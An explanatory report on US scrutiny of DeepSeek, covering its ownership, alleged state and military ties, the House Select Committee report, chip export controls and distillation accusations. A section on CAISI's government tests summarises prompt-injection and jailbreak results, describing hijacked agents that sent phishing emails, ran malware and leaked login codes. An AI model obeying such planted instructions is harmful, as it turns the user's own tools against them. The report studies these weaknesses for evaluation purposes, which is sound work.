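# US government scrutiny of DeepSeek and its leadership

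## Who runs DeepSeek, and what ties to the Chinese state are alleged?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, near Shanghai. It develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and gives most of them away. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded the company in 2023 and still controls it. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when it released its R1 model and its chatbot topped Apple's App Store. Since then, members of Congress and federal officials have accused DeepSeek of spying on its users, censoring its answers, copying American models, evading American chip rules and helping China's armed forces. Much of the American government has barred its staff from using the chatbot.

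R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with mathematics and programming, and on standard tests R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. Its low cost startled people. Brazil (2025), in *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cited the company's claim that it had trained V3, the model R1 is built on, for about $6 million, against an estimated $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The $6 million covered the final training run but not earlier research, salaries or buying the chips. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, lost $589 billion of market value in one day, which Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, called the largest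 such loss in US stock market history.

Officials worried instead about export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. They are based on the idea that the best models need many of the best chips, so a country without the chips should fall behind. Yet DeepSeek had nearly caught up. It may have used few chips, or weaker ones that Nvidia could legally sell, in which case the controls were delaying China less than their designers had hoped. Or it may have obtained restricted chips, in which case the controls were failing to keep them out of China.

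### The app and the models

Much of the argument about DeepSeek goes wrong because people use the name for both a chatbot and a set of models. The chatbot, available as an app or a website, sends whatever a user types to DeepSeek's servers, and the company acknowledged in its privacy policy in early 2025 that it kept this data in China. R1, one of the models, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers, so an American firm that runs R1 in its own data centre sends nothing to DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

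So the complaint about user data concerns the app. Brazil found that the hosted chatbot censored itself in real time on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and noted some commentators' argument that training had also put part of the censorship into the weights, so that every copy would include it. DeepSeek released the weights but not its training data or training code, so outsiders could not check from the published files what hardware it had used.

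Some in Congress regard open weights as the greater danger. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee), the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a Chinese model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This concern is about what the model might do inside those products, and it applies even if no data goes back to China.

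### Who owns it

Liang studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. From 2008 he and friends from the university worked on computer-driven trading strategies, and they later founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. By 2020 the fund was hiring many AI specialists. Griessel reports that Frank Wang once offered Liang the chance to co-found what became the drone maker DJI. DeepSeek began as a spin-off from High-Flyer, which provided about $420 million in early funding and shared its computing cluster.

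In early 2025 Liang controlled DeepSeek through a partnership named Ningbo Cheng'en and other affiliated firms. The partnership held 99% of DeepSeek, and Liang owned most of the partnership. He held the remaining 1% himself.

DeepSeek began with private capital, which Liang drew from a hedge fund he already owned. In *Built and Owned* (2026), the data company WireScreen traced the shareholders of five leading Chinese AI developers through Chinese corporate filings and found that none of the five had begun as a state-owned company. WireScreen puts Liang's holding in DeepSeek at 81.6%, a figure that measures something different from the 99% and the 1%. Those are direct holdings, as listed on DeepSeek's own register before any outsider had invested. The 81.6% is a look-through interest as of August 2026, which WireScreen calculated by following each shareholder back to its owners and adding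 up what reached Liang by every route. For example, someone who owned 60% of a partnership holding 99% of a company, plus 1% of the company directly, would have a look-through interest of 60.4%.

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang personally invested around 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, after speculation that a state chip fund would lead the round. According to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, the other investors had to accept unusual terms. They paid into a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and could not sell for five years.

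The one exception was a national AI investment fund, which put in 1 billion yuan directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. WireScreen calculates the fund's stake at 0.28% and describes it as the only outside stake with voting rights. It is too small to outvote Liang on anything, and the terms Chen relayed don't mention a board seat. Still, the investment made the Chinese state a shareholder in its own name, on better terms than Tencent, the internet company that had put in ten times as much.

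DeepSeek raised much more state money in a second round in October 2026. State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan, up from 2% in June, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described some of them as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), citing registration records, reports that the whole round bought 17.3% of the company, so the state investors' part comes to a little under 5% of DeepSeek. If Liang, the founder, bought no new shares, his stake has fallen from 81.6% to roughly 67%.

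China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, is one of the new investors. It supplied about 7.7% of the round, or a little over 1% of DeepSeek. The stake matters more than its size suggests because the Pentagon lists China Mobile as a Chinese military company, a label under section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act for firms it considers tied to China's military. In 2025 the Select Committee tried to connect DeepSeek to China Mobile through computer code on a login page. China Mobile's shareholding is now a financial connection between them, but neither Yicai Global nor 杨 gives the voting terms.

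### Officials, subsidies and a professor

Before any of this money arrived, the case that DeepSeek had state ties rested on Liang's contacts and surroundings. The contacts are well documented because Chinese state media publicised them. On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, Liang spoke at a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held with experts and business people to hear comments on the government's annual work report. On 17 February, Liang was in the audience in Beijing when Xi Jinping addressed the heads of private companies, among them Jack Ma of Alibaba and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei. The January invitation is more telling because somebody senior thought Liang worth hearing a week before the crash in Nvidia's shares made DeepSeek famous abroad. Neither event is evidence that Liang took instructions, and a Chinese founder could hardly have declined either invitation.

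High-Flyer's status as a "high-tech enterprise" is weak evidence of ties to the Chinese state. It is a tax category for companies that meet requirements for research spending and staff. They pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%, and several hundred thousand Chinese companies qualify.

The Select Committee also emphasised DeepSeek's location. DeepSeek and High-Flyer are in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a heavily subsidised district that local and national officials want to turn into a Chinese Silicon Valley. The city's 2021 AI plan invokes the "spirit" of Xi Jinping Thought, which is standard wording in Chinese official plans, though it sounds sinister in an American report. Brazil's article, which the committee drew on, documents the corridor's purpose and public backing but does not identify any grant to DeepSeek.

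Zhejiang Lab is a similar case. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set it up in 2017 to do strategic research, and China's science ministry described it as the "core soul" of the corridor. The committee listed the lab among DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's ties. Brazil shows that the lab and the company belong to the same regional cluster, but the article cites no contract, joint project, or transfer of money or staff between them, so the alleged tie is a weak inference from association.

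Liang does have a personal link to Xiang Zhiyu, his university supervisor. Brazil writes that Liang "appears" to have first studied AI under Xiang, and found one paper they wrote together, from 2011, on a method for keeping a moving camera trained on its target. Most of Xiang's work is civilian, such as reading traffic lights, detecting pedestrians and steering cars through cities. Some of it has military uses, including work on drone swarms and on vehicles that must cross rough country without satellite navigation. Xiang also co-wrote a 2011 paper on tracking ground targets from unmanned aircraft, but with another student or colleague, not Liang. The committee left out the word "appears" and the fact that most of Xiang's work is civilian, and said that Liang had studied under a man whose research included battlefield systems. That is true, but it is almost no evidence of what DeepSeek did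 fourteen years later.

Reports of travel limits would be more serious, if true, because they concern control over people. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They are consistent with the state treating DeepSeek's engineers as a national asset, but also with the company fearing the loss of its secrets and staff.

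### The claim of military support

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that the company had shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, provided technology services to military research institutions, and tried to get around the chip controls.

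As evidence, the official said that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and of bodies linked to the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the count. Even if it is right, it supports less than the official claimed, since the army can download an open-weight model like anybody else, and a purchasing notice for a server able to run DeepSeek may involve no dealings with the company. The official's case therefore depends on the further claim that DeepSeek's help went beyond open access to its models, for which the official offered no public evidence.

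The procurement evidence has since become more specific. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency account of the November 2026 joint House report, describes a notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The notice included a request for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other records concerned servers for a command system that could run either DeepSeek or Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. It is fair to conclude that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models, including for offensive training. But the two committees identified no live operation in which it had done so. They also described visits by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit, but these were to the offices of a different developer, Zhipu, and the committees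 had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel.

Some of the government's case may be secret, since the joint report has a classified annex. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that officials came close to putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The White House reportedly held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between President Trump and Xi. This suggests that some officials found the evidence good enough to act on, but outsiders cannot judge from it whether those officials were right.

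### The argument from Chinese law

Even if every tie alleged above proved unfounded, critics of the app would still have an argument, and I think most of the careful ones base their case on it.

DeepSeek's app stores its data in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep that assistance secret. The Cybersecurity Law, also of 2017, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate with their requests for data. So the state can demand the data DeepSeek holds, regardless of what Liang wants, and users would probably never find out.

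Defenders of Chinese firms point out that American law can also compel companies to hand over data. Critics answer that an American company can challenge the order in an independent court, and sometimes wins, while a Chinese company has no comparable recourse. That seems right, and it makes this the strongest argument about the app. But it shows only what the Chinese state could do, and no public evidence shows that Beijing has ever demanded DeepSeek's user data. The argument also applies equally to every company that keeps its data in China, so it gives no reason to single out DeepSeek, and it doesn't apply to a copy of R1 running on a computer in the United States.

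### What DeepSeek and Beijing have replied

DeepSeek seldom answers accusations. It did not respond to Reuters about the State Department official's claims, and there is no known public statement by the company or Liang on the alleged ties to the state or military. Liang gave long interviews to a Chinese business publication in 2023 and 2024, but they dealt with research, hiring and the shortage of chips.

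DeepSeek has denied using illegally imported chips. Brazil also attributes to it a claim that no user data went back to China, which is hard to reconcile with its privacy policy. The company has told regulators somewhat more than it has told journalists. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority promptly blocked the app. A few weeks later it was more conciliatory with South Korea's regulator, admitting that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law.

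The Chinese government has been more willing to comment. In February 2025 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. The word "illegally" weakens this denial considerably, because critics object to what Chinese law permits. When the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, the Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the order. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) quotes no answer from the ministry on military procurement or intelligence work. The ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese businesses, and said that Chinese AI companies had complied with the laws of the countries where they operate.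 DeepSeek itself had not told the South Koreans that it had complied with their laws.

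## What did the House report allege, and how good is its evidence?

The Select Committee gathered most of the accusations against DeepSeek into *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released together on 16 April 2025. The main text is only eleven pages, and the committee relied on other people's tests for its technical claims. It drew on news reports, blog posts by security companies, estimates by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Chinese laws and corporate filings. It also met executives of American AI companies and received a letter from OpenAI. The committee kept that letter and the corporate filings in its own files, so outsiders can't check them. It recorded no request to DeepSeek for comment and printed no reply from the company.

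The committee wrote that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that the chatbot covertly manipulates its answers to suit the Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. It said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models unlawfully. It also wrote that DeepSeek appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that now need an export licence.

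The report makes two groups of recommendations. Eight of the ten items in the first group concern export controls, and include more money for BIS, controls on more chips, rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware that reveals where a chip is. The other two are security standards to help AI developers resist copying, and a ban on federal purchase and use of Chinese models. In the second group, which is about avoiding "strategic surprise", the committee asks the national security agencies to monitor China's progress towards advanced AI, include AI in their exercises and prepare contingency plans. The committee's first finding concerns spying on Americans, but none of its recommendations would stop an ordinary American from installing the app.

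The two parties announced the report in separate, nearly identical press releases that differ on how certain the copying is. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the Republican version, says DeepSeek was "trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) says it was "likely trained" that way, which is closer to the report. The Republicans also included a statistic about censorship that the Democrats left out.

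Both releases go further than the report in other places. They describe DeepSeek as ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought, whereas the committee wrote only that this doctrine guided the innovation district where the company has its offices. They accuse DeepSeek of sending data to the Communist Party "covertly", though the committee noted that the company admits sending it to China. They also misspell Liang's name.

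### User data

The report's central claim, that Americans' data goes to China, is true, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy. The committee listed chat histories, device details and how a person types among the data the company collects. The committee has weaker evidence for two other claims, about poor encryption and about China Mobile.

On encryption, the committee wrote that DeepSeek sends "much of its data without meaningful security measures", and cited a consumer technology site. NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, had found a narrower problem when it ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices. The developers had switched off an Apple safeguard against unencrypted traffic, and when a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device data unencrypted, including language settings and operating system details. Anyone watching the network could read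 that data, and an attacker in the right position could alter it. But the addresses that NowSecure lists for chats, logins and message history all use encrypted connections. A reader of the House report could easily conclude that conversations were sent unprotected, which NowSecure's technical results don't show.

The app also used an outdated cipher, with the key written into the app itself, and left usernames and passwords in a cache that somebody holding the unlocked phone could recover. The committee asked why anyone would design an app this way. Carelessness is a better explanation than espionage, since a government that can demand the data from DeepSeek's servers has little need to intercept it on the way there, and poor encryption mostly helps other eavesdroppers.

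NowSecure also found that the app sent device and performance data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, registered to an American telecommunications company. NowSecure pointed out that a server's location does not determine who can read its data. NowSecure sells app testing and urged organisations to ban DeepSeek's app, but it also acknowledged that many other apps collect similar data.

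American AI companies also collect a lot of data. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025), an analysis for Tech Policy Press, quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who said that American models "also ingest all of our data" and that their makers don't explain how they use it. This is a reasonable complaint about the committee's tone and an argument for a general privacy law, but it does not address the concern about which government can access the data.

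The China Mobile claim began with Feroot Security, a Canadian company that examined the login page of DeepSeek's website. It found heavily disguised code containing links to China Mobile's computer systems for verifying people's identities. Two academics, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, checked the finding at the Associated Press's request and confirmed that the code was there (Tau, 2025, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*). None of the researchers saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, though they could not rule out that it did for some users. They did not examine the mobile app.

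Reardon thought the code was probably active for certain users or login methods. It could let China Mobile's customers sign in with their phone numbers, which would be ordinary on a Chinese website. Nobody has established this, but it fits the lack of any transfer in the North American tests at least as well as spying does.

The committee acknowledged that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but even this overstates its evidence, because it implies that some transmission had occurred and only the amount was in doubt. In the next paragraph, the committee wrote without qualification that DeepSeek, by relying on China Mobile's infrastructure, "ensures that Americans' data is stored and transmitted" through networks the Chinese government controls. The executive summary has no caveat. The published evidence shows that Americans' data goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, but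 not that any of it goes to China Mobile.

### Censorship and the 85% figure

The committee wrote that DeepSeek alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The figure comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a January 2025 blog post by Ian Webster, a founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models. To find out what DeepSeek's R1 model would refuse to discuss, Webster wrote questions on subjects that the Communist Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, and used AI to generate more. That gave him 1,360 prompts, about 20 on each subject. One was a request for ways to get round media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei.

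Webster noticed that R1 skipped its usual written reasoning when it gave a stock patriotic reply, so he counted every answer without reasoning as censored. About 85% of answers met this test, which is the 1,156 in his title. He found that most of the remaining questions were not specific enough to China to trigger the censorship.

The 85% figure is the share of answers that DeepSeek censored in a collection of questions Webster had built to provoke censorship. The committee described it more or less correctly, but the Republican press release wrongly claimed that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" are manipulated, which would include answers about ordinary subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one in a hundred of the questions people ask DeepSeek were on a subject like Webster's, the model would, at his rate, censor fewer than one answer in a hundred.

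Webster also thought the censorship was crude. He could get around it by not mentioning China or by asking for fiction, and he guessed that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities. Later versions were stricter. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that V3 gave complete answers to 52% of its sensitive questions in Chinese, while the original R1 did so for only 30%. R1-0528, the May 2025 update, relied more on evasive stock answers that read like official statements. This evidence, which appeared two months after the House report, supports the committee's general point better than the 85% figure does, because it compares successive models on the same kind of question.

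### The government's own tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives results from 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

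The widest gaps were in security. CAISI tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that in the full evaluation the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

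CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated misleading party narratives. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models scored between 2% and 3%. Webster's figure of 85% is far higher because that test counts a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square as censorship, even if the model repeats no falsehood. For Americans using the model in English, outright propaganda was fairly rare by CAISI's measure, and refusals and evasions were the more common problem.

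Because CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models on its own machines, its results show that part of the censorship is in the weights, which was still uncertain in early 2025. A company that runs DeepSeek's models in an American data centre therefore gets that censorship, as well as the vulnerability to hijacking.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump had directed it, in his AI plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, responded to the results by saying that "American AI dominates". But unlike most of the evidence against DeepSeek, the public parts of the evaluation can be repeated by anyone who downloads the same weights.

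Some of the results quickly became outdated. In September 2025, CAISI found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published in May, found that DeepSeek's newer model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the best American models, a larger gap than DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested. The second evaluation covers ability and cost but not hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship, so the 2025 security figures may not apply to V4.

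In late 2025, CAISI tested a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, and remarked that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was still the most censored Chinese model it had examined. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the two models' answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of party talking points. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September and warned against comparing the new scores with the earlier ones, so the rise from 12% is not evidence that DeepSeek's models had become more censored.

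### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the practice is disputed when the strong model belongs to a competitor.

OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It said they had also used its models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data, and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models. The committee said DeepSeek's staff had also used false names and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. Other American executives told it they had "high confidence" that the copying took place.

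OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and stood to gain from the accusation. It is also the only party that can see its own account records, which it has not published. Those records would be far better evidence than similar phrasing, because the internet is full of text written by ChatGPT and any model trained on web pages will pick up some of its phrasing. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, though the model's step-by-step answers might have been enough to train a rival, and that distillation could be difficult to prove.

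The committee described the alleged copying in several ways that are not equivalent. It used "potential unauthorized distillation" in the heading of the relevant section, called the copying a violation of terms of service in the text, and used the words "unlawful" and "stealing" in the executive summary. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. If a customer breaks those terms, OpenAI can close the account or sue, but a breach of contract is not in itself theft or any other crime. False names and disguised payments might support a claim of fraud, but the committee didn't make that argument. Its section on distillation cites only OpenAI's letter and terms, with no statute or court ruling.

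DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1 with the reviewers' questions and the company's replies. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from other models. They had trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. Particle News' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* adds that the researchers conceded the underlying model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web.

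This denial is narrower than it first appears. DeepSeek could have trained R1 exactly as it described and still have used OpenAI's models to grade answers or clean up data, so its statement and much of OpenAI's could both be true. The review also didn't give outsiders a way to check. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", but he was referring to its algorithms. Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticized the paper for covering the training data in only one sentence of its main text.

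Distillation would not in any case explain all of DeepSeek's success. Huot-Marchand compared the House report with a warning published a month earlier by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The center wrote that DeepSeek had made "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own" and that policymakers would be making a great mistake if they attributed the company's achievements to theft and propaganda. The committee conceded in its recommendations that China could still innovate rapidly, but its findings don't mention any technical advances of DeepSeek's own.

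The accusations grew during 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through a combined 24,000 fake accounts, according to the headline of Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic could not say precisely how much the three had gained, and none of them had answered Fox's request for comment. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that by April the White House was complaining of "industrial-scale" campaigns. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek. China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

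On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most detailed official accusation so far in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names six Chinese developers. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for R1 and V3, and that the Chinese government probably knew what the six companies were doing. They said such companies reach American models through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams and through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

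Three agencies with access to intelligence are a more serious source than a competitor's letter, but their account of DeepSeek contains an obvious mistake. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies specify the R1 of early 2025, though perhaps they had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, came out early enough for DeepSeek to have used them.

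The list of skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied also oddly omits mathematics, R1's best-known strength, though it includes legal work and several kinds of writing. The agencies do list mathematics for Moonshot. The advisory cites billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) over millions of requests, but these are totals for all six companies. The advisory makes it more likely that DeepSeek distilled American models on a large scale, but it does not show how much of R1's ability came from doing so.

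Beijing replied the next day. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, who urged Washington to stop "making unfounded accusations and smearing China" and credited China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. She did not address the list of models or the resellers, and the article has no comment from DeepSeek.

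## Did DeepSeek obtain chips that US law barred it from having?

DeepSeek probably obtained some chips that American law barred Nvidia from selling to China, but nobody has published proof, and the number is likely much smaller than a reader of the House report would think. The Select Committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly uses "tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted from export" to China. A company that had bought all its chips legally could fit that description, because as the rules changed, a chip that Nvidia could sell freely one year might need a licence the next.

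### The rules and the chips made to fit them

BIS issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for sale to China if it reached both of two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. BIS scored computing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performed each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and its successor, the H100, about 15,800, and both reached the data limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The government had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 to stop selling the two chips to China without a licence.

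Nvidia responded in early 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100 with its links to other chips slowed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 did AI calculations as fast as the H100, but Nvidia could sell it to China because it reached only one of the two limits. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on data transfer speed and relying on computing power, so the H800 needed a licence too.

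Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only about 2,370. That made it poorly suited to training models, but its fast memory made it good at running finished ones. Nvidia sold it in China from early 2024. On 15 April 2025, the day before the House report came out, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 as well. The Trump administration changed course in July and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

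In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. A month later BIS relaxed its licensing policy to match. Reuters then reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases of H200s by DeepSeek, so the company may since have acquired some legally.

### The estimate of 60,000 chips

The committee took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, which estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types.

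| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | From 2020 until August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | From early 2023 until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | From early 2024 until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If the estimate is right and all the chips are in China, somebody must have broken the rules to get the 10,000 H100s there. DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought the other 50,000 legally.

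The likelihood that DeepSeek's chips were bought legally varies by model. High-Flyer built its A100 cluster in 2021, before any controls, and DeepSeek's researchers described the cluster in a 2024 paper. The H20s must have been legal, since SemiAnalysis made its estimate more than two months before the licence requirement. The H800s are less certain, because Nvidia could legally sell them for only about seven months and no purchase records are public. If DeepSeek bought all its H800s after October 2023, the number of illegally supplied chips would rise to 20,000, or a third of the total.

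All four types needed a licence on the day the committee published its report, so "currently restricted" covered all 60,000 chips. The committee probably did not intend to include the H20s, since it recommended adding them to the controls and so had evidently written the text before Nvidia's announcement. Without the H20s, the phrase covers 30,000 chips, which is still three times the number that must have come through illegal channels. Export controls apply to a chip when somebody sells or ships it, and they don't oblige a Chinese company to return one it bought earlier.

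Even the 10,000 H100s may not all be evidence of smuggling. SemiAnalysis published an estimate without invoices or an inventory, and the committee wrote that DeepSeek is "likely to have current access to" these chips. A Chinese company could get access by renting H100s in a Malaysian data centre, without any chip entering China. Better evidence of illegal supply came in June 2025, when three people told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban. They also said it had far fewer than the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, had claimed in January.

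### DeepSeek's account and Nvidia's

DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their December 2024 paper on V3 that they had trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. The figures are consistent, since a cluster that size provides about 49,000 chip-hours a day and would finish in 57 days. The cluster would use only a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had. In their *Nature* paper, the researchers reported that they did the main training of R1 on 512 H800s and acknowledged using A100s for earlier experiments on smaller models.

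The V3 paper offers some indirect support for this account. It describes reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips. This sacrifices considerable computing power and makes more sense on an H800, which has slowed links, than on an H100. But DeepSeek's papers cover the final training runs and give few details about the hardware used for the many earlier experiments. DeepSeek could have trained V3 exactly as described and still have owned smuggled H100s. Despite its denials, the company has not published a list of the chips it owns.

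Nvidia has broadly supported DeepSeek's account. On the day the House report came out, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, asking for details of the company's large customers in China and Southeast Asia and for its communications with DeepSeek. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where. In June 2025 it told Reuters that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

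Nvidia is not a neutral source, because evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales. It also can't fully track a chip after a server maker or reseller sells it.

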